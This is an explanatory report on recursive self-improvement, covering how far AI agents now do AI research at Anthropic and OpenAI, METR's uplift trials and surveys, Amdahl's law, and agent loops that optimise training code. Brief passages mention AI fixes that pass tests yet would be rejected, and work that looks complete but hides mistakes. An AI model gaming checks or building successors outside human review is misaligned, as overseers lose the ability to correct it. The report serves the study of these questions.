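# Recursive improvement: AI systems that help build better AI and better security tools

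## What is the loop, and when does it count as recursive?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a better AI system, which then builds a better one still. The idea dates from the 1960s and was speculative for most of its history, but in 2026 it partly describes how the leading AI companies work. AISI's *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026, describes the work these companies now give to AI agents, systems that use tools to take actions over many steps. The agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI calls this growing delegation AI R&D automation, and uses RSI for a process that needs no human intervention at any stage.

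Companies use the term more loosely. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reported in September 2026 that some use RSI to mean AI giving any feedback on how to improve a model, while others mean AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, so RSI already exists under the loose definition. Under the strict one, it has not begun, at least publicly. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues for the think tank RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. From here on, this report uses RSI in the strict sense.

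### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that generate text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). To build one, developers first collect text and code, then clean them, because poor-quality data lead to poor-quality predictions (*Understanding AI*). Language models already do much of this cleaning. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes developers using models as judges "at massive scale" to filter training data.

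Developers also choose an architecture, the layout of the network. Many frontier models now use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. In an example from *Understanding AI*, a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) uses only 32 billion per token. An AI system can propose a new layout, but testing it takes a lot of resources. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore expect AI to boost architecture research less than work that takes few resources to check.

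In the next stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next token in enormous amounts of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Many changes at this stage are easy to check. A LessWrong forum post, *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement*, lists kernel and compiler optimisation (making the low-level programs on the chips run faster) and possibly hyperparameter search (finding good settings for a training run) as tasks that give quick results and need little deep theory.

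A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it on many examples of tasks with correct responses, which the Belfer Center calls instruction tuning. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks inside an "environment", such as a folder of broken code. A scorer (a test or judge) decides whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. AI can build the environments as well as judge the attempts. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than he could have written himself.

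Evaluation and deployment are the last steps in the sequence. Developers test the model for abilities and dangers, often using another model to grade the answers, and then put it to use. Internal use matters more to the loop than public release. Toner and colleagues note that researchers often start working with a new model before the public can.

Toner and colleagues also sort the work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor runs, fix bugs and build datasets. In mid-2025, AI appeared most useful for engineering, especially coding.

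### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company gives its researchers a new model to use as an agent. The agent proposes or receives an idea for a better training method, writes the code, runs a trial on a small model and reports the result. Most ideas fail, but the company uses the ones that work in its next large training run. That run produces a more capable model, which the company again gives to its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI that then finds better algorithms.

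Each turn of the loop uses computing power ("compute") in three ways. Inference compute runs the finished model, here the agents doing research. Experimental compute is used for trials, and training compute for the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its R&D compute on final training runs and the other 90% on training that never directly shaped a public product. They found no public data on the share of R&D spending that goes to inference.

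The loop passes algorithmic efficiency from one turn to the next. Cunningham and colleagues define this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. They put the gain between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700, measured by the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. People made most of that progress before AI agents could contribute much, so the figure shows how much room for improvement there was but provides little evidence about the loop.

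*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the improver as a research arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, so no single program needs to rewrite itself. It counts the loop as recursive if improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. By that test, a rising share of AI labour is weak evidence of recursion, because a company could have agents write nearly all its code and still not get its next model any sooner.

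Security has a similar loop. A model that is better at coding finds more of the flaws that attackers could exploit, and it helps write patches and defences against them. In July 2026, AISI published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform. Attackers can use the same skill, so this loop is also a race between attackers and defenders.

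### From Good's machine to the present use

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this loop in an essay written in 1964 and published in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", a line quoted in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

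The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it in 2001 and 2008, and think he may have coined it. Early on, he imagined a "seed AI", a program that understands its own source code well enough to rewrite it. In 2008 he debated the prospect with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project could leap so far ahead of the rest of the world. Their exchange became known as the "foom" debate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* explains that "foom" is the sound one might imagine an intelligence explosion making.

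In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) takes the view that recursive self-improvement moved out of theory because frontier models became able to program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently over long periods. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) recounts how the phrase spread on social media in June 2026, after Anthropic reported how much of its code Claude was writing. By then its meaning had drifted some way from Yudkowsky's program, and the "self" that improves is now closer to a company's research operation than to a piece of software.

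Good shows that a capable enough machine could design a better one, but not that the improvements would come faster, so his "unquestionably" is unjustified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each machine does research twice as fast as its predecessor and that the first needs a year to design its successor. If every further step of the same size takes three times as much research as the last, the second machine needs 18 months, the third 27, and the fourth more than three years. Every machine still designs a better one, but progress keeps slowing. If each step takes only one and a half times as much research as the last, the intervals shrink to nine months, then under seven, then about five, and infinitely many generations fit into four years.

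So the conclusion depends on whether ability grows faster than difficulty, which Good's essay does not settle. The historical evidence is discouraging for his argument. Cunningham and colleagues point to research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research effort because ideas became harder to find. AI may differ because the research effort itself can grow with each generation, but whether it does differ needs to be measured.

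### Four things that go by one name

Cunningham and colleagues separate such questions by defining four terms that people often confuse. The middle column below follows their definitions, and the last column adds what each term leaves open.

| Term | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today return as its inputs tomorrow | Whether progress speeds up; most technologies arguably have such loops |
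| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies hand over the work; slow adoption or regulation could keep people in it |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems suffice to accelerate progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute | How long the acceleration lasts |
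| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Where physical limits make the equations stop applying |

Full automation is the step from "AI could do all this research" to "AI does it", and it does not entail acceleration. The slow case in the invented numbers above has no humans in it at all. Nor does acceleration entail full automation. The definition asks that human labour stop growing, so a company with a fixed staff of researchers could in principle meet it while those researchers still chose every project. (The exact condition comes down to whether the combined feedback is strong enough to outrun diminishing returns.)

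Progress can also accelerate without an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, in which capability reaches infinity by a finite date. Suppose successive generations of AI take 12 months, then 9, then 7.5, approaching a minimum of six because a training run cannot go any faster. Progress keeps accelerating, but capability remains finite on every date. Few people outside economics use the strict meaning. Toner and colleagues, like most writers on AI policy, use "intelligence explosion" for capabilities growing extremely rapidly as AI-driven improvements compound. When the phrase appears in a forecast, it helps to check which meaning the forecaster had in mind.

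### Degrees of recursion

Self-improvement in AI can mean anything from a chatbot correcting its own draft to a system building its successor. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 research papers from 2024 to 2026 by two questions about each system.

One way these loops differ is in what the system improves. It may improve its behaviour in use, including its prompts, memory and tools, while the underlying model stays fixed. It may update the model's own parameters by training on data or rewards that the model generates. It can also improve the evaluator, the signal that defines "better", or the research process itself.

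Loops also differ in who validates the improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite validates changes, and people audit outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review.

Nearly all the papers fall in the middle case, with a human on the loop. Chen and colleagues call most of this work bounded self-refinement, because the system improves against a fixed outside standard. They reserve "open-ended RSI" for a system that also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed standard outside it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an older scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which similarly distinguishes weak RSI, which optimises within a fixed framework and runs into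 diminishing returns, from strong RSI, which improves the ability to improve.

This is a different test from AISI's. A laboratory that let agents build the next model with nobody involved, but always against the same fixed benchmarks, would have RSI in AISI's sense but only a closed, bounded loop on Chen and colleagues' grid. The grid is more informative because it shows where people are involved and what they still control. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could see industrial practice only through what companies publish. The most advanced loops are probably inside companies, so the grid may miss them.

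Public evidence suggests that people are still needed at the start and end of the process. Yang, a researcher quoted by Der Spiegel (2026), would not call present practice genuine RSI, because humans decide which part of the code the AI should improve and AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. But in a letter that the prime minister cited on 30 November 2026, AISI wrote that the prospect of RSI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A Chinese preprint grades systems from Level 1 to Level 5. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, said that the preprint describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

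### Two yardsticks for capability

Showing that the loop is speeding up requires a measure of how capable a model is. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the two measures in common use both have flaws.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per AI model. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that an AI model scores well where its capability exceeds the difficulty. Averaging would not work, because different models have taken different tests and the old tests have become too easy. The fitted estimates put models that never took the same test on one scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a score of 150 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 75. Anthropic has its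 own version, the AECI.

The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, uses a more natural unit, hours of human work. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (or, for a stricter figure, 80% of the time). Hindustan Times reported that the horizon of Anthropic's models rose from a little under an hour in early 2025 to more than a working day by June 2026. An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that anyone could leave the model alone for a day, since the model fails half the tasks of that length.

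Neither yardstick measures the ability to find better algorithms, which is what drives the loop. Cunningham and colleagues separate this "narrow" capability from the "broad" capabilities that matter to the wider economy. The two could diverge if AI became very good at optimising training code, where tests can check a result in minutes, but improved much more slowly at work that is hard to check. A general index would then understate the loop's speed, while a measure built on software tasks would overstate what the new models could do in the rest of the economy.

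## How much of AI development do AI systems do, and how much time does it save?

Two quantities describe how far recursive improvement has progressed inside a company: the share of the work that AI systems do, and uplift, which is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. A large share does not guarantee a large uplift. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, but nobody would say that they do nearly all the work of software engineering.

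AI companies mostly publish the share of work that AI does. Uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI, is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the AI. Published estimates of uplift range from below one, meaning the AI slowed people down, to twelve.

### The companies' own figures

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. As of May, Claude, the company's family of models, had written more than 80% of the code merged into the shared codebase that Anthropic's products run on. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure is probably too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated files that no person typed. Anthropic's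 leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

Google has reported that the share of its new code generated by AI rose from 25% to 50%, and then to 75%. These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because Google counts new code and Anthropic counts merged lines. A percentage of lines also doesn't show whether an engineer accepted an autocomplete suggestion or an agent built a feature overnight.

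Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the number had stayed flat. The company calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Anthropic's third figure is the success rate of Claude Code sessions. A Claude model reads each session and marks it successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally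 take two to three days.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which it reported in September 2026, covers more than code. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends on Claude's judgement of what counts as leading.

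Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures in the June article were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the assessment, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to The Indian Express, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as an assistant. This finding is compatible with an index of 26%, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, but it suggests that the index does not mean a quarter of the staff have become unnecessary.

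OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. It has also reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff has risen a hundredfold. This figure measures the compute used rather than the work it produces, and the starting share may have been very small.

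In October, OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, with no human intervention. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures came out in November and were reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs and 58% for analysis to 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing software for running finished models.

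A system that fails at, or needs help with, about two-thirds of tasks shorter than a working day can do a task of several days only if someone guides it, which is presumably why the definition of "intern" includes human direction. These results are also worse than the time horizons described above suggest, since by that measure leading models could do tasks longer than a full working day with 50% success by June. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this kind of gap that benchmarks overstate what models can do, because tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed are tidier than most real work. He adds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

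However, the trend in OpenAI's data is less certain than the gap. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The success rates understate the agents' improvement if researchers now delegate messier work than they did in March, and overstate it if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

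According to the same OpenAI figures, agents now work 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day, up from 0.5. One agent workday is eight hours of continuous running. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. The median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used about $23,000. These 5.7 agent workdays are not equivalent to the work of 5.7 extra colleagues, because some of the hours go into failed attempts and people have to check the rest.

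### What is still left to people

OpenAI's staff credit humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's recent flagship models. According to iXBT, researchers in safety and in post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) credited people with all of the key ideas, although models helped carry them out. But pretraining researchers had worked out some decisions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

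Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the session up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, as better 64% of the time.

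Those percentages apply only to moments that Anthropic chose because the human had erred. In a second test, on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time. So a current model can often improve on a researcher's bad decision, but a company that let it overrule its researchers at every step would lose many sound ones. The comparison between models is more informative than either percentage, and it shows improvement over five months.

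Outside tests with stricter standards for finished work have had less favourable results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### What controlled trials found

The cleanest way to measure uplift is to give people AI for some tasks, chosen at random, and withhold it for others. METR did this in spring 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, as Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes. Each developer listed real tasks from their own projects, mostly an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned the 246 tasks to two groups, one where developers could use any AI tool and one where they could use none. The developers made their estimates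 before they knew the assignments, so the estimates gave a fair baseline for comparing the two groups.

AI made the developers 19% slower. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, so an AI tool had less to add. They also mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the slowdown is out of date. Their misjudgment of the time saved matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

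METR (2026) reported in February that when it tried to repeat the trial with newer models, an increasing share of developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks they chose. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Both effects remove the cases where developers expect AI to help most, so the measured speed-up is probably a lower bound.

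Parallel work also makes it harder to measure the time developers spend. If a developer sets three agents to work on three tasks at once and finishes them all in two hours, timing each task separately gives a total of six hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models, unlike those of early 2025, do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure the speedup.

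METR's pilot from November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

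Everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could pick work that suited the AI. But the result measures the gain from one model to the next, so the gain over working without AI could be considerably higher. The task also favours AI because an agent can tell clearly, within minutes, whether a script runs faster. Most research decisions are harder and slower to check.

By contrast, an accidental experiment suggests that a better model does little to help developers get more work merged. A US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, so its users in Claude Code had to work with older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared their work before and after the order. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of her paper, reports that developers got changes merged at almost the same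 rate. It also reports that five model upgrades in 2026 had no reliable effect, while starting to use a coding agent raised the number of merged changes far more than upgrading did.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Opus 4.8 is a later model than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so the developers who fell back to it lost less capability. The number of merged changes also depends on how quickly colleagues review them and how much work is waiting, and neither changes when a model is unavailable for less than three weeks. A better model may therefore well speed up each job without increasing the number of jobs finished.

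### What people say when asked

Surveys are cheaper to run than trials and give higher estimates. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked, and 3 times as fast. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents answered 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

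METR expects AI to increase the speed of work more than its value. Suppose a researcher used to run the ten most promising experiments on a list of thirty, and with AI runs all thirty in the same time. Speed has tripled, but the additional twenty experiments didn't seem worth running before, so the total value may have risen by only half.

Estimates from Anthropic are higher still. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The poll question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and it cites METR's finding that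 developers can overestimate their gains.

Others are more doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the number, if true, would imply a radically earlier date for advanced AI. It asks Anthropic to specify what kind of speed-up the company believes in, or else consider leaving such surveys out of its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR thought the results were little help in judging the level of risk.

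By October, self-reported productivity had tripled again. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a gain for an individual is not the same as a gain for the company.

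A rise from 4 to 12 in seven months may still mean something. The polls differ in format and in who answered, but worse guessing is unlikely to explain a threefold increase. It is safer to conclude only that staff found the newer models much more useful, without putting a number on the difference. Even Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic with access to all the redacted evidence, wrote in a post that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

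OpenAI took a different and arguably better approach, asking 101 of its researchers what they would give up for three months to keep their access to frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that a team at 60% strength with agents is worth as much as a full team without them, which implies that agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. This assumes that output is proportional to headcount, which probably makes the estimate too high, because in practice a team would let its least essential members go first. Still, when researchers had to weigh agents against something else they valued, the result was much closer to METR's survey than to Anthropic's polls.

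### Why counts of code and self-reports run high

Some of the additional code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would have tolerated the errors rather than spend four years of an engineer's time on them, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of a good engineer's salary.

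More code also does not mean that more software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). These results are for software in general. At an AI company, the release that matters is a better model, and lines of code are an even less direct measure of that.

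The quality of AI-written code is a further difficulty. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects, counts an AI's fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes. Anthropic's figures are less exposed to this problem because they count only code the company merged, and many of its staff think Claude's code has caught up with human code in quality since late 2025. But reviewers can miss problems when the amount of code grows eightfold. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers find that AI work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

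People also give AI the jobs it does well, so they overestimate the time it saves if they generalise from those jobs to the whole week. The follow-up trial had the opposite problem, because developers kept those jobs out of it. Even for a single task, people have to estimate how long it would have taken without AI, and the 2025 trial showed that experienced developers could be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

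The eightfold rise in code is still informative. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line is as good and concise as before, the rise implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

As a simplified example, suppose a researcher spent half the week coding and half on other work before AI. Suppose also that extra code can partly substitute for other work, so doubling the code raises research output but less than doubles it. A standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, makes output proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5, where the exponents are the shares of time. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

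The uplift could be lower if each experiment needed fixed amounts of code and other work, with neither able to substitute for the other. But researchers wrote eight times as much code, which suggests that the extra code was worth something to them. As a commenter on Kwa's note observes, if the amounts were fixed, researchers who used their time well would never have written that much. Even if coding took no time, they could only double the time they spent on other work, from half the week to all of it. They could then run twice as many experiments, which would need twice as much code.

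The assumptions about time and quality are the weak points. If coding took only a quarter of the week, the formula gives a factor of 8^0.25, or 1.7. If half of the new lines are padding, the true increase in code is fourfold, and a researcher who coded half the time gains only a factor of 2. Code that takes almost no effort to produce can also get written even if it isn't worth much, so researchers may be less careful with it than the argument requires.

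### Amdahl's law

Even an accurate figure for one kind of work says little about the whole job. In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers: when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that have not changed limit the total gain. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

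times faster.

If AI speeds up 80% of the work in a researcher's 40-hour week by a factor of 12, those 32 hours shrink to 2 hours 40 minutes. The researcher still spends the other eight hours discussing results and deciding what to try next, which AI doesn't speed up. The week's work now takes 10 hours 40 minutes. That is 3.75 times faster overall, less than a third of the speedup the researcher experiences while working with the AI. The eight hours now make up three-quarters of the working time, up from a fifth.

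| Share of work that AI speeds up | That work goes 3 times faster | 12 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 7.7 | 20 |

The table gives the speed-up of the whole job. Once the AI is fast, making it even faster helps little. With 80% of the work covered, going from 12 times to infinitely fast raises the total speed-up only from 3.75 to 5 times. Extending AI to more of the work helps far more, which is why the evidence on research judgement matters so much. If an agent could also do six of the remaining eight hours of work, at the same speed as the rest, the total would rise from 3.75 to 7.7 times.

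AI can also create work. If the researcher spends four extra hours a week reading what the agents produced, the total in the example drops from 3.75 to 2.7. Anthropic says that human code review became a new bottleneck as the amount of code grew, so it now has Claude review every proposed change as well. A retrospective test found that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. The company also says its staff come up with more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

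The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, so it can also mislead if applied too rigidly. In practice, people shift towards work that has become quicker, for example by testing five variants of an idea instead of arguing about which one to test. Kwa's argument relies on this substitution, and where it works, the law understates the gain.

The same calculation applies to a company. If all of Anthropic's researchers did their own work 12 times faster, their experiments would still have to wait for chips, and a long training run would take as many weeks as before. So employees who report a factor of 12 could be right even if, as METR estimates, Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as calling the interviews and surveys "consistent with" such a doubling, but also "challenging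 to interpret". The interviews and surveys would be about as consistent with a factor of 1.5 or 3, so the rate of progress has to be measured from the models themselves.

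## Can AI systems improve training code, training methods and architectures on their own?

The uplift figures are for people working with AI. To build its own successor, an AI system would also have to find improvements without human guidance. Researchers have tested this on tasks ranging from improving a few hundred lines of training code to solving open research problems. The results depend heavily on whether a computer can score each attempt quickly and how much work people have already put into the starting point.

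### Propose, run, score, keep or discard

Most of these experiments use the same procedure. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public project by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, shows it in its simplest form. Three files matter. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the model and the training program, and the agent may rewrite any part of it. The third contains plain-language instructions from a person. One round goes as follows:

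1. The agent looks at the current training code and the earlier results, and picks a change, such as a larger batch size or a different kind of layer.
2. It edits the training file and starts a training run, which stops after five minutes.
3. The scoring code measures how well the new model predicts text that it has not seen.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next round. If not, it goes back to the previous version.

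An agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight. The fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable, because a bigger model that learns more from each batch but runs more slowly gets no extra time. But the agent finds whatever works best in five minutes on that machine, so it will discard a change that helps only later in training.

Critics told Karpathy that companies had run such loops for years under the name AutoML (automated machine learning). Kahn (2026) explains in *The Karpathy Loop* that AutoML systems mostly choose changes at random or by evolutionary rules, whereas an agent can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write any code it needs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve took the newer approach in 2025, and METR (2026) lists it among the systems that have sped up the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

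The keep-or-discard rule can keep a change that scored better only by chance, because training is partly random and the same code gets a slightly different score each time. If an agent tries 700 changes that have no effect, and each measurement has a typical random error of 0.5%, the luckiest change will look about 1.5% better than the starting point. Careful experimenters therefore run the winners again, and several of the gains below shrank or vanished in these reruns.

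### Training code

Anthropic runs the same speed test on every new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

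Anthropic calls the latest result superhuman, which seems fair for this one task. But it warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up. The human figure covers a working day at most, so the test doesn't show what a person could achieve in a month. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same task.

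Karpathy started from better code. His nanochat project measures how long it takes to train a model that outperforms GPT-2 on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). By early March 2026 he had cut this to 2.02 hours. According to Kahn, Karpathy then left an agent to work on a smaller model for two days, and it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. When he applied the agent's improvements to the full model, which has twice as many layers, the training time fell to 1.80 hours, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. That is a cut of 11%, or about 0.6% per change. Most of the saving came from training on about 8% less text.

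This gain was probably not luck, since Karpathy repeated the final run five times and the average score was well above GPT-2's. The previous record, which cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came mainly from switching to a different dataset that a nanochat user had discovered. The agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made that change, because it isn't allowed to edit the data. Restricting what an agent may edit can therefore rule out a bigger improvement than any the agent finds.

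The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test, because so many people have already worked on it. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight GPUs as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. An AI agent shares credit with a human for four of the records. METR classified all 77 by how original the idea was and rated those four shallow or moderate. Recent human records got similar ratings, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. One of the agents also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed.

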